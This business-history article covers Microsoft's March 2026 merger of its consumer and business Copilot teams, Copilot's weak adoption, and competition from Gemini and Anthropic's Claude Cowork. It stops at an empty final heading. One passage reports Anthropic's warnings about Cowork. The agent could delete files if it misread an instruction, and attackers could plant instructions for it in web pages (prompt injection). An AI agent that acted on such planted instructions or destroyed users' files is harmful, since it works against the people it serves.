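# Microsoft's March 2026 reorganization of Copilot and Mustafa Suleyman's move to superintelligence work

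## Copilot, Microsoft AI and Mustafa Suleyman before March 2026

On 17 March 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, merged the two teams that built Copilot, the company's AI assistant. Jacob Andreou, a former executive of the social media company Snap, took over the combined product. Mustafa Suleyman, who had run the consumer half for two years, turned to building Microsoft's own AI models and to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The memos that Nadella and Suleyman (2026) published as *Announcing Copilot leadership update* matter because Microsoft sells Copilot to office workers and had until then run it mainly on OpenAI's models.

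### One name, two products

Copilot is Microsoft's name for its AI assistants. A person types or speaks a request in ordinary language, and a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, writes the reply. Microsoft already had GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, when it added a chatbot called Bing Chat to its search engine in February 2023. Bing Chat became the consumer Copilot.

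The business product followed on 16 March 2023. *Introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Microsoft, 2023) presented an assistant inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, part of the Office suite that Microsoft now sells as Microsoft 365. A layer of software between the user and the language models fetches material from the Microsoft Graph, the service that links a customer's emails, documents, calendars, chats, meetings and contacts. The models, which at launch included OpenAI's GPT-4, then use the request and that material to write an answer. An employee could ask for a note telling the team how the product strategy had changed, and Copilot would draft one from the morning's meetings, emails and chat threads. It could use only files that the employee already had permission to open, and Microsoft promised not to train the models on customers' data or requests.

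Bing Chat, by contrast, answered from the web, with citations, and had no access to the user's work. In July 2023, Microsoft added Bing Chat Enterprise for companies worried about staff pasting confidential material into a public chatbot. It was the same web chat, but Microsoft did not save the conversations or train on them, and the main business subscriptions included it at no extra cost. Microsoft (2023), in *Introducing Bing Chat Enterprise*, priced the assistant that could read company files at 30 dollars per user per month. Bass (2023), in *Microsoft will charge you $30 per month to use A.I. tools*, noted that this was on top of what most business customers already paid for Office.

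Microsoft reports sales of the business product in seats. A seat is one paid licence for one employee, so a firm with 1,000 seats pays 30,000 dollars a month at the list price, however much its staff use Copilot. The number of seats therefore measures what customers have bought and is a poor measure of how much they use it.

By September 2023 Microsoft was already promising to bring all this together into "one experience that works across your whole life" (Microsoft, 2023, *Announcing Microsoft Copilot, your everyday AI companion*). Copilot began to appear in Windows 11 on 26 September, Microsoft 365 Copilot went on general sale to large companies on 1 November, and both versions of Bing Chat took the Copilot name on 15 November. The products remained separate, however. Directions on Microsoft (2023), a firm that analyses Microsoft's products for business customers, wrote in November that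 the reality behind the single brand was "more complex".

Microsoft used the Copilot name for several products, which could easily confuse an office worker. The free web version added "commercial data protection" when someone signed in with an eligible work account, according to *Microsoft Copilot is now generally available*. Microsoft 365 Copilot was a separate product that the employer had to buy. In January 2024 Microsoft added Copilot Pro, a $20 monthly subscription for individuals who wanted faster access to new features.

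### Suleyman's route to Microsoft

Suleyman was born in London in 1984 and left Oxford without a degree. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, a London laboratory that became one of the leaders in AI and that Google bought in 2014. He ran its applied work, finding uses for DeepMind's research in Google's products and in British hospitals. DeepMind placed him on leave in August 2019 after allegations that he had bullied staff. He moved to a policy job at Google at the end of that year and left the company in January 2022.

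Two months later he co-founded Inflection AI. Its chatbot, Pi, remembered earlier conversations and offered emotional support as well as answers. Inflection also trained its own language models under Karén Simonyan, its chief scientist and co-founder. Simonyan had earlier led work on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go.

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan, without buying Inflection. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) reports that Microsoft agreed to pay the start-up $650 million, largely for a licence to its software, and took on most of its 70 employees. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, found that Microsoft had hired almost all of Inflection's team and decided that the deal counted as a merger, although such arrangements can look like a way around merger law. It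 cleared the deal because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition.

### Who owned which Copilot

The new arrivals formed a division called Microsoft AI, or MAI, with Suleyman as chief executive and Simonyan as chief scientist. Nadella described its business as Copilot "and our other consumer AI products and research" in the memo announcing it, *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*. Suleyman took over the teams for Copilot, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser from Mikhail Parakhin. Parakhin was reportedly unhappy with the arrangement and left soon afterwards, according to Neowin's *Microsoft reshuffles Copilot leadership as it doubles down on its superintelligence mission*.

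Business Copilot stayed with Rajesh Jha, the executive in charge of Office and Windows, who continued to build what the memo called Copilot for Microsoft 365, "partnering closely with Mustafa and team". Suleyman, whom Nadella had hired "to lead Copilot", therefore led the free assistant but not the one that companies paid for. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, kept responsibility for AI strategy across the company.

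The split made some sense in 2024. Business customers wanted security controls, links to their own files and tools for administrators, and the Office organization had spent decades supplying these. A consumer chatbot had to compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT for individual users, and Nadella wrote that the incoming teams had "a new entrant energy". But the split also meant that two groups of designers and engineers shared a product name while having different ideas of what the product was for.

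*An AI companion for everyone* (Suleyman, 2024) introduced a redesigned consumer Copilot on 1 October 2024, separate from Bing and with its own interface. Quartz's *New updates to Microsoft Copilot* called it the first major initiative Suleyman had led at the company. The new Copilot clearly resembled Pi. It had a voice mode with a choice of four voices, a spoken daily digest of news and weather, and a warm, encouraging manner. In October 2025, Suleyman's *Copilot Fall Release* added 12 more features, including group conversations where up to 32 people could plan or write together with the assistant. The same release gave Copilot an animated character named Mico.

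Jha's organization was meanwhile selling Microsoft 365 Copilot, a tool for work. By September 2025 it included Researcher, which could prepare a market strategy or a quarterly report from the web and the user's own files. Copilot Studio let companies build assistants for their own procedures and choose which models to use.

Researcher is an early example of an agent, a term Microsoft has used throughout its Copilot announcements since. While a chatbot answers a question, an agent uses tools to carry out a task of many steps. It searches, opens documents, writes a draft, checks it and tries again, perhaps for many minutes, while the user does something else. In March 2026 Nadella and Suleyman gave the shift from answering questions to "executing multi-step tasks" as the first reason for the reorganization. Agents strained the old division of work because a useful agent needs the user's files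 and the Office programs, which were Jha's responsibility, as well as an interface that people like using, which was supposed to be Suleyman's strength.

### The models underneath

Copilot depended on OpenAI, whichever team built it. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019 and supplied the data centers where it trained its models. In the 2024 memo, Nadella promised to keep building infrastructure to support OpenAI's plans and to continue to build products on OpenAI's models. When Suleyman arrived with a team of model builders, Microsoft was getting its best models from OpenAI, and its contract with OpenAI limited how large a model Microsoft could train.

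The limit applied to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Building one begins with pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge and can continue a passage of text, but it needs further training to reliably follow instructions and behave like an assistant. A company can avoid the expense of pre-training by doing only the later training on another company's base model, but it then depends on that company. So when Microsoft calls a model its own, it matters a great deal whether Microsoft also made the base model.

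Microsoft first went beyond OpenAI's models in Microsoft 365 Copilot on 24 September 2025, when it added two models from Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff (Microsoft, 2025, *Expanding model choice in Microsoft 365 Copilot*). Customers who opted in could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in Researcher, and either that model or the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 to build agents in Copilot Studio. An administrator had to allow access, and the Anthropic models ran outside Microsoft's computing environment, under Anthropic's terms. OpenAI's models remained "at the heart" of the product, according to *Microsoft Begins Rolling Out More Model and Agent Options for M365 Copilot* (Foley, 2025).

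Inside Microsoft, the step was more contentious than the announcement suggests. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Microsoft's Copilot evolving to 'a Costco of AI'*, retells reporting by The Information, a technology news site, on Charles Lamanna, the executive who proposed it. In the summer of 2025, Lamanna asked Nadella to let Microsoft pay Anthropic for its models. "At the time, that was heresy," he recalled. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models at no extra cost under their partnership, and its head of sales objected to paying for others. Lamanna won approval by showing that Anthropic's models did better at calculations in Excel and made better-looking slides.

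That quarrel was about the cost of goods sold (COGS), which is what a company spends directly on supplying its product. COGS is low for traditional software, since another copy of Word costs almost nothing to make. It is higher for an AI assistant because every request occupies expensive data center chips for as long as the model is working. An employee who sends Copilot hundreds of long requests a month brings in the same 30 dollars as one who sends none, and an agent that works through a task in dozens of steps uses far more computing than a single answer does. Lowering COGS was one of the goals Nadella set for Suleyman's models in March 2026.

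In November 2025, shortly after Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their contract, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team inside Microsoft AI, which he would lead with Simonyan as chief scientist. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) defined superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks, and said that his team's version would serve people and stay under their control. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that other core Microsoft AI leaders and researchers were moving to the new work along with Simonyan.

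Suleyman said that Microsoft AI had been working toward "self-sufficiency" for about a year while also trying to extend the partnership with OpenAI (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*). He expected that getting fully onto that path would take several more years. Meanwhile, he was still running the consumer Copilot, Bing and Edge.

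### On the eve of the merger

Suleyman had, in practice, already handed over much of the consumer product. Andreou joined Microsoft AI in 2025 after eight years at Snap, and by early 2026 he was leading consumer Copilot as corporate vice president of product and growth, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft revamps Copilot structure, elevating former Snap exec*.

Leadership of the business side was changing too. Days before the merger, Microsoft announced that Jha would retire after more than 35 years at the company. CRN's *Microsoft Reorganizes Copilot Team, Names Jacob Andreou EVP Reporting To CEO Nadella* gives 1 July 2026 as the date of his move to an advisory role. Three of the executives who divided his responsibilities began reporting directly to Nadella in March. Ryan Roslansky ran Office alongside his job as chief executive of LinkedIn, the professional network that Microsoft owns.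 Perry Clarke was responsible for the core infrastructure of Microsoft 365, and Lamanna for the Copilot products that businesses use in sales, finance and other operations. For a few days that month, four executives were each responsible for part of Copilot, and only Nadella had authority over all of them.

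## Why Copilot was under pressure in early 2026

When Nadella merged the two teams, Microsoft 365 Copilot had been on sale for more than two years and few customers had bought it. On its earnings call of 28 January 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported 15 million paid Copilot seats, about 3.3 percent of its more than 450 million paid Microsoft 365 business seats.

Microsoft had never before given a figure for Copilot seats, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (2026). The 15 million excludes consumer subscriptions. Foley's *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (2026) points out that it also excludes employees who use only Copilot Chat, the assistant that business subscriptions include at no extra charge. Microsoft said there were "multiples more" of these users. The 450 million, meanwhile, includes many people who were never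 likely to buy a $30 assistant. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said on the call that the base was growing mainly among small and medium-sized businesses and frontline workers, which usually means people such as shop staff and nurses. The share among office workers was therefore probably somewhat higher than 3.3 percent.

Copilot was still a small business by Microsoft's standards. At the list price, 15 million seats would bring in $5.4 billion a year, less than 2 percent of the company's revenue at that quarter's rate, and Foley notes that Microsoft had recently been discounting. Greg DeMichillie, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, compared the 15 million seats with the roughly 35 million people paying OpenAI by summer 2025. Most of those were consumers, so the comparison is loose, but OpenAI had attracted them without an office suite to sell alongside its chatbot. "My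 conclusion is that Office isn't much of an advantage," he said, at least for getting people to pay for AI. He acknowledged that Microsoft might just have integrated Copilot badly.

### How far behind the consumer product was

Estimates of consumer Copilot's popularity differ enormously because they measure different things. Sensor Tower, an app analytics company, estimates how many people use an app on a given day. Siegler's *Microsoft Adds More Copilots to Help Copilot Copilot* quotes Sensor Tower's figures from CNBC's report on the reorganization. Ipsos (2026) polled 2,021 American adults for the research group Epoch AI on 3–6 March, asking which AI services they had used in the past week. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) gives the share of adults who ever use each chatbot, from a survey of 17–23 February. Pew surveyed more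 than 5,000 people, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*.

| What was measured | Copilot | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users of the app, February 2026 (Sensor Tower, quoted by Siegler) | 6 million | 440 million | 82 million | 9 million (March) |
| US adults who used it in the past week, March 2026 (Ipsos) | 11% | 31% | 21% | 3% |
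| US adults who ever use it, February 2026 (Pew Research Center) | 17% | 44% | 24% | 6% |

Sensor Tower counted 73 times as many users for ChatGPT as for Copilot, while Ipsos's survey found fewer than three times as many. The figures probably differ because a count of app users misses much of the use of Copilot inside Windows, the Edge browser and Office, while people answering a survey can include all of it. Pew's survey fits this explanation, since Copilot's popularity by age is roughly what would be expected of a program that people come across at work. It is similar among adults under 30 (17 percent) and those aged 50 to 64 (19 percent), and peaks at 22 percent among those aged 30 to 49. ChatGPT's popularity falls steeply with age, from 61 percent of adults under 30 to 37 percent of those aged 50 to 64.

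The six million figure is a fairly good measure of how many people sought Copilot out, but a poor one of how many used it at all. Microsoft's own count was much larger, at 150 million monthly users across its Copilots, including free ones. That was still well short of the 650 million monthly users for Gemini and 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT given in TechFinitive's *Microsoft is pushing Copilot AI hard; figures suggest users are less convinced*. Claude's lead over Copilot in the app figures was new and possibly temporary, since Anthropic was in the news that month over a dispute with the US Department of Defense.

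### What people chose when they had a choice

Employers can buy Copilot for staff who would rather use something else, so sales alone don't show which assistant people prefer. Recon Analytics, a market research firm, asks people who pay for an AI chatbot which one they mainly use. Copilot's share fell from 18.8 percent in July 2025 to 11.5 percent in January 2026, according to *Microsoft's Copilot Reorganisation*, an analysis by the Microsoft licensing consultancy SAMexpert. In January, ChatGPT had 55.2 percent and Gemini had 15.7 percent. Gemini had gained about three points over the six months, so it must have overtaken Copilot for second place in that period.

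Recon's survey has more than 6,000 respondents a week, according to an article by an outside contributor on GeekWire. Only some of them pay for a chatbot, but even with 1,000 paying respondents, a seven-point fall would be far too large to be due to chance. Copilot could still have gained subscribers while its share shrank, if the number of people paying for chatbots grew by more than about 64 percent in those six months.

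In February the Wall Street Journal reported that Copilot was struggling even in companies that already paid for Microsoft's software. Current and former Microsoft employees told the newspaper that workers were ignoring the built-in tools or turning to rival ones, according to TechFinitive. The Journal also cited research by the bank Citi that put the share of Copilot seats in use at only 10 percent. Microsoft disputed this and said customers were using most of the seats they had paid for. Neither side's evidence is public, so the 10 percent figure is weak evidence.

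Microsoft also replied that its 15 million seats were more than twice what some of its closest competitors had. It credited OpenAI with 7 million workplace seats, Google's Gemini with about 8 million and Anthropic with 300,000 business customers. The Anthropic figure isn't comparable, because one business customer may have thousands of employees. The other two are fair comparisons, and they are evidence against calling Copilot a failure, since it was probably the market leader among assistants sold to employers by the seat. But twice as many seats as OpenAI was a modest result for Microsoft, which was selling to companies that already used its software, heard from its salespeople and kept their documents on its servers.

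Forrester, a research firm that advises corporate technology buyers, described adoption early in 2026 as "measured — even cautious". According to SAMexpert's summary of Forrester's findings, most organizations were still running trials, and their technology chiefs wanted to see specific results before buying more. Some of the caution was therefore about AI at work in general, and a better Copilot would not have removed it at once.

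### Complaints about the product

Some of the pressure, though, came from problems with Copilot itself. In the summer of 2025, customers were telling Microsoft that the assistant was buggy and not good enough at automating work in Excel or PowerPoint, according to The Information's *How Microsoft’s New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella*. These complaints led Lamanna to ask Nadella for Anthropic's models. They were serious because an assistant built into Office should have had an edge over a browser chatbot when working with spreadsheets and slides.

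Other people objected to having Copilot at all. The Star's *Microsoft's Copilot is getting lapped by 900 million ChatGPT downloads* (2025) describes Tyson Jominy, who usually opened Copilot by accidentally hitting a key that used to be a control key. He preferred ChatGPT on his phone. TechFinitive most often found complaints that users could not easily switch Copilot off, that its names were confusing and that it lagged behind rivals. Microsoft seems to have accepted some of this criticism. By March it was no longer actively developing the Copilot features it had planned for Windows notifications, Settings and File Explorer, according to a Windows Central report that SAMexpert cites.

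Confusion over names could also affect how employees judged the product. *Microsoft's Satya Nadella bet big on OpenAI and Copilot* (Oreskovic, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Microsoft at one point offered more than a dozen versions of Copilot. An employee who had tried only a free version, which could not see her email, might reasonably have told her manager that Copilot did not work. Fortune (2026) adds that the split between consumer and commercial teams made a unified plan for AI difficult. *Microsoft Overhauls Copilot Leadership to Drive Enterprise Adoption* (Law, 2026) also lists the separate teams among the causes of slow adoption. This is plausible, but the split does not explain all the problems listed, such as Copilot's poor performance with spreadsheets.

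### Google's advantage

Google was the competitor most similar to Microsoft, with its own office suite, browser, search engine and cloud business. It also trained its own models, and Gemini 3, released in November 2025, was among the strongest available that winter. Google could therefore adapt the model to its products without another company's approval, whereas Copilot ran mainly on models from OpenAI, whose ChatGPT was competing for the same users.

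Google had more places than Microsoft to put its model in front of people. Its search engine had about 90 percent of the market in February 2026 and Bing had about 5 percent, according to StatCounter figures reported by SAMexpert. Someone who typed a question into Google could switch to AI Mode, where Gemini writes the answer, without having decided to try a chatbot. Google also controls Chrome and Android, the operating system on most of the world's smartphones. Windows 11 had a billion users, but Microsoft had no phone operating system, so it had to persuade phone users to download an app.

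In mid-March 2026, Google made Personal Intelligence, previously limited to paying subscribers, free for all consumers in the United States. The feature lets Gemini draw on users' Gmail and Google Photos with their permission, for example to find hotel bookings in old messages and plan a trip around them. Oreskovic's newsletter reported the change alongside the Copilot reorganization. Microsoft had offered business customers a similar feature for their email since 2023, but charged extra for it.

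Price also mattered in the workplace market. Since January 2025, Google has included Gemini in its business subscriptions to Workspace, the suite that competes with Microsoft 365. Companies on Workspace therefore already had an assistant and did not have to decide whether one was worth another $30 per employee. The bundling also makes seat counts harder to compare, because the 8 million Gemini seats Microsoft cited may leave out people who get Gemini with Workspace.

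Gemini was still not the default choice. Morning Consult's *The Dynamics Shaping the Consumer AI Category in 2026* (2026) calls it a strong second and finds that most consumers, given the choice, still go to ChatGPT. Google also could not easily reach the files of a company that kept everything in Microsoft 365. But Google could wait, since Gemini reached new users each time Google added it to a product they already had.

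### Claude Cowork

On 12 January 2026, Anthropic, which had no office suite or operating system, introduced Claude Cowork, an agent that works directly on the files on a person's computer. Anthropic had noticed that users of Claude Code, its earlier agent for programmers, were also giving it all sorts of other work. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) presents the new tool as a version of Claude Code for everyone else, built on the same foundations.

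The user gives Claude access to a folder and describes the result they want. Claude makes a plan and works through it, reading, changing and creating files and reporting on its progress. It can turn screenshots of receipts into a spreadsheet of expenses, or scattered notes into a first draft of a report. Connectors give it access to information in other services, and a companion tool for Chrome lets it do tasks on websites. The user can queue more jobs before the first is finished.

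Claude asks before taking any significant action and can open only files the user has shared. But Anthropic warned that Claude could delete files if it misunderstood an instruction. It also warned of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions for the agent in a web page or other content. These were good reasons for a cautious company to wait, and Anthropic called the product a research preview.

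*Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Cowork was at first available only to subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month. It also ran only on Apple computers. Anthropic opened it to its cheaper individual plan on 16 January and to business plans on 23 January, and released a Windows version on 10 February. In four weeks, Cowork had gone from an experiment for enthusiasts to a product that ordinary office workers could install alongside Excel.

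AI agents alarmed investors in business software because most of that software is sold per employee. If a company pays for 1,000 seats in a sales-tracking program and agents take over most of the searching and typing, perhaps only 300 people will still need to open it. The seller would then lose 70 percent of its income from that customer, even though the program does as much work as before. Agents also make it easier to leave an established product. Companies put off changing software partly because staff would have to learn new screens, but an agent can operate an unfamiliar screen without training, as *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, explains. Customers may also use AI to write their own replacements. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, replaced the program it had been paying for to manage its website with one it built itself.

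According to the same article, software that rests on private data, legal compliance or a large network of users will be much harder to displace. Microsoft 365 has a good deal of that protection, because companies rely on it to control who can read each document, keep records and exchange files with other companies that use it. Copilot had less, because if Cowork could make the spreadsheet and draft the report from a folder of ordinary Office files, an employer could keep Microsoft 365 and do without the $30 assistant.

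### The fall in software shares

On 30 January Anthropic released 11 plugins that adapted Cowork to particular kinds of work, including law, sales, marketing and financial analysis. On Tuesday 3 February the S&P 500 software and services index fell nearly 4 percent. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell almost 16 percent that day. By Wednesday's close the index had fallen for six straight sessions, losing nearly 13 percent in total, and was 26 percent below its October peak, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026).

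Many analysts thought this reaction was excessive. Mark Murphy of JPMorgan said it "feels like an illogical leap" to suppose that a plugin would replace the software large companies run on. In an interview for *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026), Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush argued that companies with thousands of employees had built their procedures around existing products and could not switch quickly. The shares kept falling anyway. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* reports that the index lost 25 percent between Cowork's launch and 23 February. It recovered a little the next day, when Anthropic announced plugins that connect to products such as Salesforce and Docusign instead of bypassing them.

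The worst of Microsoft's losses came before Anthropic released the plugins and had other causes. Microsoft's shares fell by 10 percent on 29 January, the day after the earnings call and the day before the release, erasing $357 billion in market value. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026) ranks this as the second-largest loss of value by any company in a single session. Microsoft belongs to the software index, so that day would account for over two-fifths of the $830 billion that, by Reuters' count, the sector lost between 28 January and 4 February.

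Revenue rose 17 percent to $81.3 billion, and profit beat forecasts. According to GeekWire, investors had three larger worries than Copilot. Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, had grown 38 percent, but investors had privately hoped for 39.4 percent. Spending on data centers and equipment had risen 66 percent in a year, to $37.5 billion for the quarter. OpenAI, which was still losing money, accounted for 45 percent of the $625 billion of work that customers had contracted for but Microsoft had not yet delivered.

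Copilot was nevertheless part of those worries. Hood told investors that demand for computing exceeded supply and that Microsoft had to divide its new chips between Azure's customers and its own products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft could not rent out the chips it used for Copilot, so 3.3 percent looked worse than it would have for an ordinary Office add-on. UBS analysts said that Microsoft still had to "prove" that these were good investments. They also concluded from talking to customers that Copilot was not the reason for the growth in Microsoft 365's business revenue.

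Hood had said on the call that Copilot was making an increasing contribution to Microsoft 365's business revenue, which rose by 16 percent in the quarter to about $24.5 billion, an increase of some $3.4 billion. Fifteen million Copilot seats at full price would yield $1.35 billion a quarter. Even if Microsoft had sold every seat within the past year, that would explain only about 40 percent of the increase, so Copilot was contributing something, but most of the growth must have come from elsewhere.

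### Microsoft's case for patience

On the call, Nadella argued that Copilot was growing quickly, that large organizations were buying it in bulk, and that it was changing from a chatbot into a set of agents. He supported all three claims with figures, most of them growth rates.

Microsoft had added seats at a rate "up over 160%" on the year before. Some accounts of the call did not distinguish this from growth in the total number of seats, which need not have been as fast. The total had probably still grown a lot. In 2024 stock analysts estimated that Microsoft had sold between 400,000 and 4 million seats, a range that Siegler quoted at the time, and 15 million is almost four times the top of that range.

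Nadella also said that the number of daily users of Microsoft 365 Copilot had grown tenfold in a year and that the average user was having twice as many conversations. He gave no starting number for either. SAMexpert finds the tenfold rise unimpressive next to the six million daily users in Sensor Tower's data, but that figure is for the consumer app, while the tenfold rise is for the business product. A better reason for caution is that Microsoft had been putting Copilot in front of many more people. Neowin's *"Microslop" memes aside, Microsoft says Copilot is booming (but there's a catch)* cites critics who say this forced exposure inflated the growth rates. Someone who clicks on a new button in Word counts as a user that day, even if Copilot didn't help. The doubling of conversations is harder to dismiss, because many new casual users should, if anything, lower the average.

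Nadella claimed that daily users of the consumer Copilot app had nearly tripled. If Sensor Tower's estimate for February is about right, the number rose from roughly two million to six million in a year, and Gemini had almost 14 times as many.

The large customers were the stronger part of the argument. The number of organizations with more than 35,000 seats had tripled, though Nadella did not say how many there were. The advertising group Publicis had bought more than 95,000 seats, enough for nearly all its employees. Nadella also named Fiserv, ING, NASA, the University of Kentucky, the University of Manchester, the US Department of the Interior and Westpac as buyers of more than 35,000 seats each. Organizations that size usually try a product before buying it for everyone, so these orders suggest that some trials had gone well. Together the eight buyers account for at least 340,000 seats,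 or a little over 2 percent of the 15 million.

In June, Okemwa (2026) reported in *Shareholders say Microsoft’s AI story doesn’t match reality as Azure's growth plateaus* that shareholders had sued Microsoft, accusing it of misleading investors with overly rosy claims about Copilot and its partnership with OpenAI. The lawsuit alone does not show that the claims were false.

January's adoption figures came too early to be a good test of Nadella's point about agents. Microsoft had introduced Agent 365, a product for managing a company's agents, only that quarter. Copilot Tasks, a consumer agent that works in the background with its own browser, reached a small group of testers on 26 February. Nadella said that more than 80 percent of the 500 largest American companies had active agents built with Microsoft's simpler tools, but that figure would include companies with only one.

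Customers were already using Anthropic's agent, and people were praising it for handling complex tasks with little supervision. Eight days before the reorganization, Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, its own agent for office work, which it had based on Anthropic's product (Sophia, 2026, *Microsoft rejigs Copilot teams, freeing up AI chief for superintelligence push*).

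## What the March announcement changed, and how the structure was revised by October

On 17 March, Microsoft announced that it was combining its consumer and business Copilot teams. Nadella divided the work into four areas and gave them to five executives, with nobody below him in charge of all four. By October, one of the five was leaving, another had moved to an architecture job, and Charles Lamanna had taken over most of what those two had run.

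### The four areas

In the memos that Nadella and Suleyman sent to employees that morning, Nadella listed the areas as the Copilot experience, the Copilot platform, the Microsoft 365 apps and AI models. He did not define them, but an example shows roughly how they differ. Suppose an employee asks Copilot in Excel to forecast sales from last quarter's figures. The experience includes the panel where she types her request and the way the answer appears. The platform is the software behind the panel, which finds the right files, checks that she may open them and passes everything to a model. Excel is one of the apps, and the model writes the formulas.

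Jacob Andreou leads the Copilot experience for people at home and at work. Nadella put him in charge of design, product, engineering and growth (getting more people to use Copilot and keep using it). Andreou rose from corporate vice president to executive vice president and now reports to Nadella. He also keeps what Suleyman's memo calls a "dotted line" to Suleyman, his previous boss, which means he consults Suleyman but answers to Nadella. Nadella did not mention this arrangement, and SAMexpert regards it as routine coordination and advises against reading more into it.

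Andreou was an unusual choice to run software for large companies, because his experience was in consumer products. He helped Snap grow from 80 million daily users to more than 360 million, according to SAMexpert, and then spent about two years at Greylock, a venture capital firm. He appealed to Nadella partly because of Copilot Tasks, Microsoft's new consumer agent. *The 33-year-old executive Satya Nadella is trusting to save Microsoft’s AI strategy* (Herrera, 2026) describes Andreou trying it out by having it order a McDonald's cheeseburger to his apartment, which was there when he got home. His team had built Tasks in about two months, and the speed impressed Nadella.

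Nadella put Ryan Roslansky, Perry Clarke and Lamanna jointly in charge of the platform and the apps, without making any one of them responsible for either area. Their existing jobs suggested how they might share the work. Roslansky had run Office since June 2025, according to Reuters' *LinkedIn CEO to take over Office, more AI duties* (2025). Clarke ran the core services, and Lamanna ran the business applications.

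Suleyman leads work on the models and still reports to Nadella, who asked him for models that score better on tests, cost less to run, meet the needs of business customers and lead to research breakthroughs. Suleyman spoke of delivering "world class models" over the next five years and promised "enterprise tuned lineages", meaning families of models adapted to business work, for use across Microsoft's products.

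The five executives form the Copilot Leadership Team. Nadella gave them a few weeks to align their staff. Suleyman described a more ambitious group that would plan Copilot's brand, features, models and infrastructure together. In *Microsoft Reorgs Its AI Businesses*, Thurrott complains that Nadella never really explained the team. The complaint is fair, because neither Nadella nor Suleyman told employees who would chair it, how it would make decisions or what would happen when its members disagreed.

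### Two announcements in five days

Rajesh Jha had announced his retirement on 12 March. In the memos Microsoft (2026) published that day, Jha named four of his subordinates who would report directly to Nadella: Roslansky, Clarke, Lamanna and Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows and the Surface computers. CRN's *Microsoft’s Rajesh Jha To Retire, CEO Satya Nadella Promotes Seven Executives* lists three further promotions, of Jeff Teper to executive vice president and of Sumit Chauhan and Kirk Koenigsbauer to president.

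Jha planned a slow handover with as few changes as possible. He and his managers would use the months until June to settle the new structure and "decision ownership", in time for the financial year starting on 1 July. Five days after he set out this plan, Nadella made three of Jha's four successors joint leaders of a larger Copilot organization that included Suleyman's consumer team.

| Responsibility | Early March 2026 | After 17 March |
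|---|---|---|
| Consumer Copilot | Andreou, under Suleyman | Andreou, under Nadella |
| Interface of the business Copilot | Roslansky, under Jha | Andreou, under Nadella |
| Word, Excel and the other Office apps | Roslansky, under Jha | Roslansky, Clarke and Lamanna jointly |
| Platform and core services | Clarke and Lamanna, under Jha | Roslansky, Clarke and Lamanna jointly |
| Microsoft's own AI models | Suleyman, under Nadella | Suleyman, under Nadella |
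| Windows | Davuluri, under Jha | Davuluri, outside the Copilot Leadership Team |

Sources disagree about when the three joint leaders began reporting to Nadella. GeekWire wrote in March that they had already started. Warren, in *Microsoft’s Office and LinkedIn chief now runs Teams in latest reshuffle*, gives the date as 30 June, after Jha had left. Warren's date is probably right, since it comes from reporting on internal memos in May and fits Jha's timetable. If so, Andreou reported to Nadella for more than three months while the platform and app leaders still reported to Jha.

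Nadella was bringing two product teams together, but the other announcement, Jha's departure, partly worked against this by removing the one executive who had authority over most of the business product. Until March, Jha could settle disputes between the Excel team and the people who ran the servers, and Suleyman could do the same for the consumer Copilot. Afterwards, a dispute between any two of the four areas could go up to the chief executive.

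### Organizing by layers of software

Nadella closed his memo with the principle behind the design: "Our org boundaries will simply reflect system architecture and product shape." He wrote that this would let Microsoft build more coherent products and keep up with improving models.

Until then Microsoft had organized Copilot by type of customer. Nadella instead gave each layer of the software to one team, whoever the customer is. In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway observed that organizations tend to design systems that copy their own lines of communication. By that reasoning, a company with two Copilot teams will eventually build two Copilots, so Nadella was trying to get a single Copilot by having the same teams build it for every customer.

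If the reorganization works, Copilot will behave the same way at home and at the office, and Microsoft will avoid building everything twice. Keeping the models as a separate layer should also make it easier to swap one for another, which matters because Microsoft buys models from OpenAI and Anthropic while training its own.

The disadvantage is that most useful features require changes to several layers. The Excel forecast needs changes to the panel, the way the platform fetches data, Excel and perhaps the model. Under the March structure, those changes involved at least three executives of equal rank. Organizing by customer had been wasteful, but a team could often finish a feature without outside help.

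Because the principle ties organizational boundaries to the software, it also gives Nadella a reason to reorganize whenever the software changes. SAMexpert counts March 2026 as the fifth restructuring of Microsoft's AI work in two and a half years, although the first on its list, in September 2023, was mainly the launch of the Copilot brand. Microsoft restructured the work twice more by October.

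### What the memos left open

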